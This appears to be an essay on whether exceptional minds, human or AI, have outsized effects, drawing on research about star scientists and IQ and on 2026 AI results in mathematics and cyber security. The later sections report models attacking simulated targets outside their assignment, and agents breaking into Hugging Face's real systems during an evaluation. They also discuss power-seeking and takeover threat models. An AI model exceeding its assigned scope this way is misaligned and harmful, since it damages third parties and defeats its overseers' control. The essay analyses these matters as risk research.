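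Without a particular scientist, some of their discoveries might have been delayed much longer than others. Special relativity would probably have been delayed only a few years without Einstein, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of its mathematics before he published it in 1905. General relativity, which came ten years later, might have been delayed by decades. David Hilbert arrived at its equations at almost the same time as Einstein, but he had been working from Einstein's ideas.

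Being far ahead of others isn't enough to have a large impact. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone understood their importance or used them until other botanists rediscovered them independently in 1900. Genetics grew rapidly only after that, so Mendel changed the course of biology much less than his ability would suggest.

Merton thought simultaneous discovery was compatible with the existence of genius. He found that about thirty other scientists, some of them geniuses themselves, had between them also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Others could have made any one of these discoveries without Kelvin, but it would have taken a large group of very good physicists to replace him. This seems the fairest way to describe von Neumann too. It supports a weaker premise than the one in the reply, namely that an exceptional mind can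 be worth many excellent ones, usually because it reaches results sooner, and that results only one person could ever have reached are rare.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists have tried to estimate how much difference a leading scientist makes by studying what happens when one dies unexpectedly. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) looked at 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors and compared them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died.

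After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output fell by 8 percent, or by 5 percent excluding papers they would have written with the star. Both figures give more weight to papers in influential journals. The loss took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors never made it up. The average star had 47 coauthors. If each lost 5 percent of their other work, the total loss equaled the entire output of about two and a half coauthors, on top of everything the star would have written.

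The stars seem to have supplied ideas rather than connections. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost about a further tenth of their output, while those at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. The star's ties to the panels that award government grants also made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues call this part of the evidence circumstantial, since a star could have helped coauthors in ways the data don't record, such as speaking to a journal editor on their behalf.

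A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), found much less evidence that stars raise the output of a whole field. It compared the small subfields in which 452 stars had worked before they died with similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, those extra papers had made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

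The new papers were also unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that were among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

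Few of the 452 stars could have kept rivals out directly, since only three had recently sat on grant panels and another three had edited journals. The effect was larger when the star had been especially eminent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders hadn't come earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in his or her own field.

So a field can lose one of its best people and do about as well as before. The stars in the study were much less exceptional than the minds the reply is about, though, so the finding that they were replaceable and that their fame was an obstacle to others may not extend to those minds. The stars made up about 5 percent of the profession, and anyone in the top twentieth of a large profession has hundreds or thousands of equals, unlike the one-in-many-millions person in the earlier calculation of the best person in a crowd. The study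 also doesn't count what the outsiders' old fields lost when they moved. It begins when the star dies, so earlier contributions, such as creating the subfield thirty years before, are already part of the baseline. Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying the results to fields such as pure mathematics, where people work in much smaller teams.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied what happened to university departments in Germany after the Nazis drove out Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars. According to Times Higher Education, about 18 percent of all mathematics professors in Germany lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent. The regime didn't dismiss people based on the quality of their departments, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost many good people with departments that lost few.

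Losing good professors hurt doctoral students badly. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) estimated that when the quality of a department's professors rose by one standard deviation, a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points. In *Peer Effects in Science*, which covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found no evidence that losing even excellent colleagues in the same department made the remaining professors less productive. An earlier version of that paper reports that good coauthors did matter a great deal to established professors, though. These results agree with the American finding that coauthors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere.

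Waldinger later compared the loss of scientists at German universities with the destruction of facilities by Allied bombing. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he found that losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output about four times as much as losing 10 percent of its facilities. Departments soon recovered from the bombing, but the damage from losing scientists lasted for decades. Losing the very best scientists was especially harmful. This is evidence against the view that equipment is usually the bottleneck, although equipment is also easier to replace than top scientists. The result shows how hard it was for an individual university to replace people. Science as a whole lost less, because many of the exiles kept working in Britain and America.

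### Does ability stop mattering near the top?

Someone could accept all this and still believe in diminishing returns. Perhaps scientists need to be clever, but above some level of intelligence, differences in their success come from luck, character and opportunity.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a good place to test whether differences in ability among exceptional people still affect what they achieve, because nearly all its competitors are far above the level at which ordinary tests stop distinguishing people. Teenagers try to solve six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed competitors into adulthood and found that each additional point was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations. A ten-point lead therefore corresponded to about 29 percent more publications and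 55 percent more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

Mathematical ability clearly keeps mattering even among the world's best young mathematicians, but opportunity matters too. Participants from low-income countries later received 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich ones. With each point linked to a 4.5 percent difference in citations, that gap is equivalent to about 19 points, nearly half the maximum score. The world evidently fails to use much of its exceptional talent, which is another kind of bottleneck.

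The psychologist Lewis Terman's study of gifted children is usually cited as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Starting in 1921, he followed about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 140 or more. Many became professors, lawyers or executives, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys Terman tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each won one in physics. Terman also found that the childhood IQs of the most and least successful men in the group differed by only a few points.

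The fact that none of Terman's 1,500 children won a Nobel Prize proves very little. Suppose one American in a million wins one in science. Terman's children would have had to be more than 600 times as likely to win as other people for him to expect one winner among them. Shockley and Alvarez are evidence that a childhood IQ test can miss great scientists, which is a fault of the test. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, who think Olympiads are a powerful way to find future innovators, begin their paper with a similar story about a schoolteacher who told the young Einstein he would never amount to anything.

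Later research on gifted children used a harder test, a university entrance exam in mathematics taken before age thirteen. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) studied people who had scored in the top 1 percent for their age on this exam. Even among those who later earned the same kind of degree, the higher scorers produced more patents and scientific publications. So if mathematical ability stops helping in science above some level, that level is higher than the cutoff for the top 1 percent.

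The computer scientist Ernest Davis interprets the IQ results differently. In a comment that New Savanna (2022) reprinted, he imagines a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin. Davis suspects that Einstein and Planck might not have outscored him on an IQ test. If Davis is right, a flat relation between IQ and great discoveries would show that IQ is the wrong measure of what made Einstein exceptional, and would leave open how much having more of that quality would help.

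### Earnings, citations and power

The strongest recent evidence of a plateau is *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range but levelled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between professions such as accountants, doctors, judges and professors were also unrelated to ability.

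The imperfect correlation between ability and earnings makes the level of this plateau less surprising. Suppose that both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4. The top 1 percent of earners are then on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in earnings but only about 1.1 in ability (0.4 × 2.7), even though extra ability raises expected earnings by the same amount at every level. Many very able people earn less because they were unlucky or chose lower-paid work, such as teaching mathematics. The correlation doesn't explain why the plateau is flat, because average ability in this example still rises from about 0.7 at the 95th percentile of earners to 1.1 in the top 1 percent. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers attribute the flatness to luck and family background. The test may also contribute, since the Swedish army reports results on a nine-point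 scale and gives the top mark to about one man in twenty-five, which is too coarse to distinguish a good engineer from von Neumann.

Other researchers have not found the plateau. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the Swedish study, finds that the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö reached the same conclusion for Finland and Norway in *Steeper at the Top* (2024). Since studies of neighbouring countries found the opposite, the Swedish result only weakly supports any general claim about returns to intelligence.

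Even if a plateau in pay were confirmed, it would be weak evidence about how much clever people contribute, because a wage depends on how much of the value someone keeps. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Von Neumann's computer report is an extreme case. Its circulation made the design free for everyone, so his income from it greatly understates his contribution.

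Citations are a closer measure of discovery, the subject of the reply, but they directly measure only attention. Mendel's paper on heredity received very few in its first 34 years. Power, by contrast, depends heavily on rank. Only one person can be president of the United States at a time, even if every candidate becomes twice as clever. A society could therefore gain enormously from its scientists' intelligence even if intelligence hardly predicts who holds power. Hanania's examples are mostly about power and the Olympiad evidence is about discovery, so both could be right.

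All these studies compare people with other people. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker describes IQ as a measure of differences "among humans within the restricted range they occupy". He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars, which helps people choose a car but doesn't help anyone build a supervehicle. Pinker uses this to argue against extrapolating from clever people to superintelligent machines. If he is right, it's also a mistake to extend a plateau beyond the human range, so a believer in diminishing returns who accepts his argument can't use the Swedish plateau to predict what an AI could do.

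The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that human brains have constraints unrelated to any limit on thought itself. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on little energy, and evolution didn't select for skill at algebraic number theory. He therefore sees no reason to think that humans are close to what is physically possible. This is a good argument against treating von Neumann's intelligence as the upper limit, though it doesn't show what someone smarter could accomplish.

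### Great scientists outside their fields

Pinker's other objection is that brilliance in one area may not extend to others. In their first exchange, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) had offered a much faster Einstein as an example of a superintelligence. Pinker answered that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to politics, where he called for a world government, or even to all of physics, where he was wrong in some arguments about quantum mechanics. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another genius, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to a world government. Hanania called Pinker's passage a better version of his own argument about diminishing returns.

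Von Neumann also fits the pattern. He founded game theory, yet on the most important strategic question of his time he favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. An obituary in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The government ignored his advice, and most people are now glad it did. Einstein, Russell and von Neumann recommended three different policies, so at least two of them must have been wrong.

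Pinker's examples are limited evidence because he chose them with hindsight and doesn't compare the three men with ordinary citizens or professional diplomats, who were often wrong too. Einstein also spent far more of his life on physics than on politics. He may have made political mistakes because he hadn't studied politics enough, or because nobody predicts it well, rather than because his mind worked only on physics.

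If Pinker is right, an AI that surpasses every physicist needn't surpass anyone at politics. This is a serious problem for arguments that infer superhuman ability at everything from superhuman ability at science, including Hanania's imagined machine that outmanoeuvres the Chinese Communist Party. But it doesn't weaken the reply, which requires only narrow superhuman ability. Einstein had ordinary judgement in most areas, yet his physics had an extraordinary effect. Navigation satellites still use general relativity to correct their clocks, whatever the merits of his views on world government.

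Ability in one field can also bring influence in others. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He helped draft a letter and asked Einstein to sign it, because a president would read a letter from Einstein. In the 1950s von Neumann chaired the committee that urged the United States to build intercontinental missiles, and he later joined the five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The US government listened to Einstein and von Neumann on questions of war because of their work in physics and mathematics, whether or not their judgement of war was better than other people's.

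## When superhuman ability in one domain has large effects

The second premise of the exceptional-minds reply is that an AI could be exceptional in some domains. This is easy to accept, because machines have been exceptional in a few for decades. The third premise, that some of these domains matter greatly to the world, is harder to judge. Computers have played chess better than the best humans since about 1997, but this has changed little outside chess. They have also done arithmetic better than anyone since the 1940s, and banks, airlines and hospitals now depend on them to do it.

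### Why arithmetic mattered more than chess

ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945, could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about 30 seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a person with a desk calculator. The army badly wanted those calculations, but arithmetic was so important because people could turn a huge range of other problems into sums. Within a few decades computers were running payrolls, forecasting the weather and guiding spacecraft.

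The lead in chess is also enormous. The best programs are rated around 3,600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the usual formula, a player rated 700 points higher scores about 98 percent of the available points, though this figure is only rough because people and programs have separate rating lists. But better chess moves have no use outside chess, and a chess program can't apply its skill to anything else.

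The comparison suggests four conditions under which superhuman ability in one domain has large effects:

1. People need or fear something that depends on the domain.
2. The best attempt decides the result, so many ordinary attempts can't replace it.
3. Few slow steps lie between the answer and its use.
4. Someone can turn the ability into money, influence or further abilities.

The table gives a rough rating for arithmetic and four other cases.

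| Ability | People need or fear the result | Best attempt decides | Few slow steps before use | Converts into something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | No | At first, no | Yes |
| Chess and Go | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Predicting protein structures | Yes | Yes | In laboratories, but not for drugs | Partly |
| Proving theorems | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Breaking into computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

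Machine arithmetic had large effects even though arithmetic isn't a domain where the best attempt decides the outcome. Rooms full of human clerks got the same answers as ENIAC, but far more slowly and at greater cost. So an ability can also have large effects because machines supply it in vast quantities. The best-attempt condition matters particularly for the exceptional-minds reply, which rests on the claim that quality can achieve what quantity can't.

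Computer arithmetic also took time to have large effects, because programmers had to write software and businesses had to reorganise their work around it. In 1987, more than forty years after ENIAC, the economist Robert Solow complained that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slow steps like these delay large effects but don't necessarily prevent them, so it is risky to judge a recent ability by what it has changed so far.

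### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Chess and Go both reward the single best player, and a good move takes effect immediately. Yet the effects of the programs' skill stayed almost entirely within the two games.

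People watch chess to see what other people can do, so tournaments ban computer help and the profession has survived. Players train with superhuman programs, and in Go this seems to have improved their play considerably. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared, partly because players tried more moves nobody had played before.

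AlphaGo also brought DeepMind fame and helped convince its researchers that their methods could solve scientific problems. They started working on protein structures the same year. The program's skill at Go was of no use for that work, but people used what they had learned from building it to build a different system.

### Protein structures and drugs

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment could take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many shapes as biologists had determined by experiment in the previous half century.

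Decades of attempts hadn't solved the problem of predicting protein structures, and laboratories could use AlphaFold's predictions immediately. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joins two others on the surface of the sperm. When the researchers removed Tmem81 from zebrafish and mice, the males became infertile. Without the prediction they wouldn't have known which of many proteins to test, but they still needed the animal experiments to find out whether it was right.

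The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures than those who didn't. Some of this difference may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. The estimate also suggests that AlphaFold's predictions created work for experimenters instead of replacing them.

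AlphaFold has had much less effect on approved drugs. Feng Ren and colleagues (2023) started from an AlphaFold structure of a protein involved in liver cancer and within 30 days found a molecule that binds to it, after making only seven compounds. But chemists still have to make such a molecule stronger and safer, and then doctors have to test it in people, where about nine in ten candidates fail. Most of these fail because they don't work well enough or have harmful side effects, and a protein's shape reveals little about either.

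No drug whose discovery began with an AlphaFold structure seems to have reached the market by late 2026. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis set up to design drugs with such systems, hoped to begin human trials in 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. This is weak evidence about whether AlphaFold will eventually matter for medicine, because new drugs usually take ten years or more to develop and DeepMind released the program only in 2021.

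The bottleneck argument is a better reason to expect a modest effect, because finding a protein's structure was only one of many steps in developing a drug. Experimenters already knew the structures of many proteins that interest drug companies, so predicting those structures saves no time. AlphaFold would have a larger effect if it made new kinds of drugs possible, but it is too early to tell from approval statistics whether it does.

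### Mathematics in 2026

AI improved faster at mathematics than at almost anything else in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the FrontierMath test, whose hardest tier contains research-level problems with answers that Epoch's mathematicians already know. The best system solved about 5 percent of that tier in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026, after which the tier could no longer distinguish between the best systems. Epoch corrected many faulty problems between the two results, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

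The open problems that AI solved in the same months are better evidence, because answering a question whose answer somebody already knows has no effect on the world. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, before the September test, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about when one can reverse a function built from polynomials. An explicit counterexample is easy to check with ordinary algebra software, however hard it was to find.

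Long proofs are much harder to check. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, after a finite time. The system took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

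The formal version is written in a language called Lean. A computer can check Lean code very reliably, but the check covers only what is written in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the code with OpenAI's paper and found that they don't match. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

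Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the result was correct, but they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said it was "not written for humans". Engineers already use the equations successfully, and knowing that a strange flow can break them doesn't improve any aircraft. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster expects the practical benefit to come from deeper insight, which could lead to better models of turbulence, but mathematicians have so far gained little insight from the proof.

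The AI may also have made little difference to when the problem was solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next of the seven problems to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close to a solution. They later accused OpenAI of having had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even if the company is right, the AI may have brought the result forward by only a few years or less.

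#### Seven hundred manuscripts

The release of 6 October is harder to dismiss in this way because of its breadth. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful chat service at the time. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly all the results from a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof took a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

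A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two other papers. It also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but few people could have read the rest by then. Computers had checked Lean versions of only about 42 percent of the main results. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some of the others to contain serious errors.

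Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can estimate how likely the model is to solve a problem somebody else chooses. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because it was hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI asking such specialised questions. If so, the total overstates how useful the model is, since people with a practical need can't choose whichever problem turns out to be solvable.

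#### A shortcut for hard problems?

Three more announcements followed on 26 October. OpenAI described its manuscripts as raw research data in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and said it had asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. The result most obviously connected to practical problems was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which Anthropic said one of its models had also disproved.

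The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and has to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every possibility takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis their work still grows exponentially in the worst case, so each added variable multiplies it by roughly the same factor. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the new algorithm's running time would grow more slowly than that, though still faster than any fixed power of n.

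Suppose the work needed to solve a problem with n variables grows as 2ⁿ. Going from 100 variables to 400 then multiplies the work by 2³⁰⁰, which is hopeless for any computer. If the work grew as 2^√n instead, the same step would multiply it by about a thousand. OpenAI's algorithm follows a different formula, and an algorithm of this kind can be slower than existing ones on every problem small enough to attempt. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) says the result won't speed up computers.

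If the proof is correct, it weakens the argument that even a very intelligent AI would make little progress on the hardest computational problems. That argument often relies on researchers' failure to find a shortcut, and an AI would have found one that most experts thought impossible. The proof wouldn't show that useful shortcuts exist, though. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, told AFP that almost nobody would notice immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thought the proof might eventually make many kinds of computing much more efficient.

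The table shows how far others had checked the main results by November.

| Result | Evidence that it is correct | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anyone can check it with algebra software | What follows from it |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof, and mathematicians who believe it | The code and the paper don't match |
| 372 groups of results | Lean versions of about 42 percent of the main results | Most of the rest |
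| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in the smallest space | OpenAI has published the manuscript | Experts are still studying it |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Lean proof of a slightly weaker result that is still sufficient | Impagliazzo, Williams and a colleague are organising an independent review |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics | None in public | A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof |

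Formal proof removes one human bottleneck in mathematics, since nobody has to check each line by hand. But people still have to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem, understand why the theorem is true and find a use for it. Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least "until next year". Review also became the slow step at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

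Mathematics is a clear case of one excellent attempt beating many ordinary ones, but the problems solved in 2026 had almost no effect outside the field. Only mathematicians cared about most of them. A method for breaking the encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages would be an exception. People would fear it even if it took only a page to write down, and an attacker could use it without understanding why it worked.

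### Computer security in 2026

People have most reason to fear such an exception in computer security. Nearly all software contains errors, and some let outsiders read or change data they shouldn't be able to access. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on software, and an attacker often needs to find only one serious flaw. In Hirshleifer's terms, attacking is a best-shot task and defending is a weakest-link task, so one exceptional attacker could have a large effect.

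An attack also needs no clinical trial or factory. Defence is slower, because someone has to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. Hacking also converts into money much more directly than most skills do, because an attacker who gets in can steal money or data that is immediately valuable. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, Bybit.

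It is less clear how close AI is to superhuman ability here. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level security exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human professional about 20 hours.

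Completing a task that professionals can also complete isn't superhuman in the sense used here, even if the machine is faster. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Anthropic's own evidence is more suggestive. The company reported that the model had found serious flaws in widely used programs, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security, so the model had found something many skilled people had missed.

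In September the institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's security filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment by corrupting software that others would install, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise reflects the models' inclinations as well as their abilities, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

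In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The break-in removes some of the doubt about whether success on an artificial network carries over to a real one. But one company's defences are weak evidence about those of a bank or an army, and many agents working together are not the same as one exceptional mind.

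Developers have also been more cautious about releasing cyber abilities than protein predictions or chess programs. DeepMind let anyone download its protein predictions, and chess programs far better than any human are free. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. It planned to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and made the public version refuse advanced requests.

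A company may gain some publicity by calling its product dangerous, but it loses sales by restricting it, so the restrictions are reasonable evidence that the developers expected large effects. The restrictions also deliberately put a slow human step back between the ability and its use. How much time defenders gain depends on how quickly others develop similar systems and how quickly programmers can fix the flaws a model finds, which could number a thousand in a week.

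### Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability

Computer security also appears on two well-known lists of abilities that would make an AI powerful. One is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) says an AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and strategy in business, politics or war.

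This definition suits the exceptional-minds reply because it doesn't require an AI to be superhuman at everything. It excludes chess because chess confers no power. But it rests on the assumption that some abilities confer power, and it includes examples of them without an explanation of what they have in common. The reply's third premise is true, almost by definition, of any system that meets it, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a particular system meets it.

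Carlsmith also requires the system to be good enough to automate the tasks almost entirely. AlphaFold doesn't meet this requirement because it does only one part of scientific research. OpenAI's mathematical model comes closer, but people still choose many of the problems, check the results and try to explain them. The strongest security models of 2026 probably come closest, but it's doubtful whether they outperform the best humans at hacking as a whole, because the available tests mostly compare them with earlier models or with estimates of how long ordinary professionals would take.

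He admits that the standard is imprecise and that the abilities that give someone power change with society and technology. In 1950, someone who could break into any computer would have had very little power, because there were few computers and no networks. Mathematical ability could similarly come to give more power if important institutions depended on a theorem that only an AI could exploit.

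Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, so the definition includes some systems that wouldn't be threatening even in large numbers. His argument about catastrophe also requires that the system make and carry out plans, and that it model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the game of Go. A system can therefore be extraordinarily skilled without any model of what its skill could be used for, in which case its effects depend on the people who use it.

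### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip machine, gave a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, names six "cognitive superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

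Bostrom's threshold is much higher than Carlsmith's. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Being better than the best individual hacker isn't enough, because governments and companies employ many thousands of hackers. As far as public evidence goes, no AI had shown any of the six superpowers by late 2026. Machines have probably passed such a threshold in arithmetic and chess, but neither is on his list.

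Bostrom's most important claim for the reply is that one ability can lead to others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills it lacked. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about the same chapter, quotes him as writing that all other intellectual abilities are "within a system's indirect reach" if the system can increase its own intelligence. If that is true, it matters less which domain an AI excels in, since even a narrow lead could become a general one.

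One reader comment in *superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers* suggests that an AI could use hacking or economic skill to make large sums of money, then buy the help of AI researchers with only human-level social skills. Another worries about an AI that only trades shares but becomes so good at it that it owns much of the world.

The cases partly support this claim. Chess skill led to nothing else in thirty years. AlphaFold led to a company that raised $600 million in 2025, but Hassabis and his colleagues had to turn the program's success into a business, since it couldn't have negotiated with investors itself. The mathematical results might one day lead to faster algorithms, and from there the obvious route to further abilities is AI research on AI, but none of the October manuscripts has yet had a publicly known effect of this kind.

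Hacking is the easiest ability to turn into other kinds of power, as the Bybit theft shows. But North Korea was still a poor, isolated country after stealing 1.5 billion dollars. Large gains also provoke a response. One reader, responding to the worry about the share-trading AI, predicted that the world would close its electronic markets and make people sign paper contracts in person before it let a single trader own everything. That may overestimate how quickly governments would notice and agree, but the claim does leave out the time it takes to gain one ability from another, during which other people can act.

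The computer scientist Davis questioned the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brainpower gave humans control over other animals. In a passage that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith makes nearly the same point about chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

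These comparisons are good evidence that extra intelligence can add little power until it crosses some threshold, but they don't show where the next threshold is, or whether there is one. Several members of the reading group thought that humans crossed theirs when they became able to pass on knowledge, so that each generation could build on the last. If so, an ability's effect depends heavily on what it can combine with. Arithmetic became powerful when programmers could combine calculations into software, but the chess programs' skill never combined with anything in a comparable way.

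A calculator or AlphaFold is superhuman at one thing and can do nothing else. Von Neumann was exceptional at a few things and competent at most others, which let him turn a reputation in mathematics into a place on government committees. The general models of 2026 resemble him more than they resemble a calculator in this respect. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can also write a convincing email and draw up a budget, though not necessarily better than a person could. Bostrom's claim may require only ordinary competence in those other tasks, provided that the AI's one exceptional ability gives it a valuable resource to use in them.

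## What copying, speed and self-improvement add

Von Neumann's abilities were lost when he died of cancer in 1957, aged 53. An AI with the same abilities needn't die. Its owners could run many copies of it, run each copy much faster than a human brain, and set the copies to work on building a better AI. Copying and speed could have large effects even if extra intelligence brings almost nothing, because they don't depend on making a single mind cleverer. But copying, speed and self-improvement each have diminishing returns too.

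### Many copies of one mind

On a best-shot task, a large crowd of independent people beats a small one because it probably includes someone more exceptional. Copies of one AI are less varied because they share the same training and blind spots, so if one misses an idea, the others probably will too.

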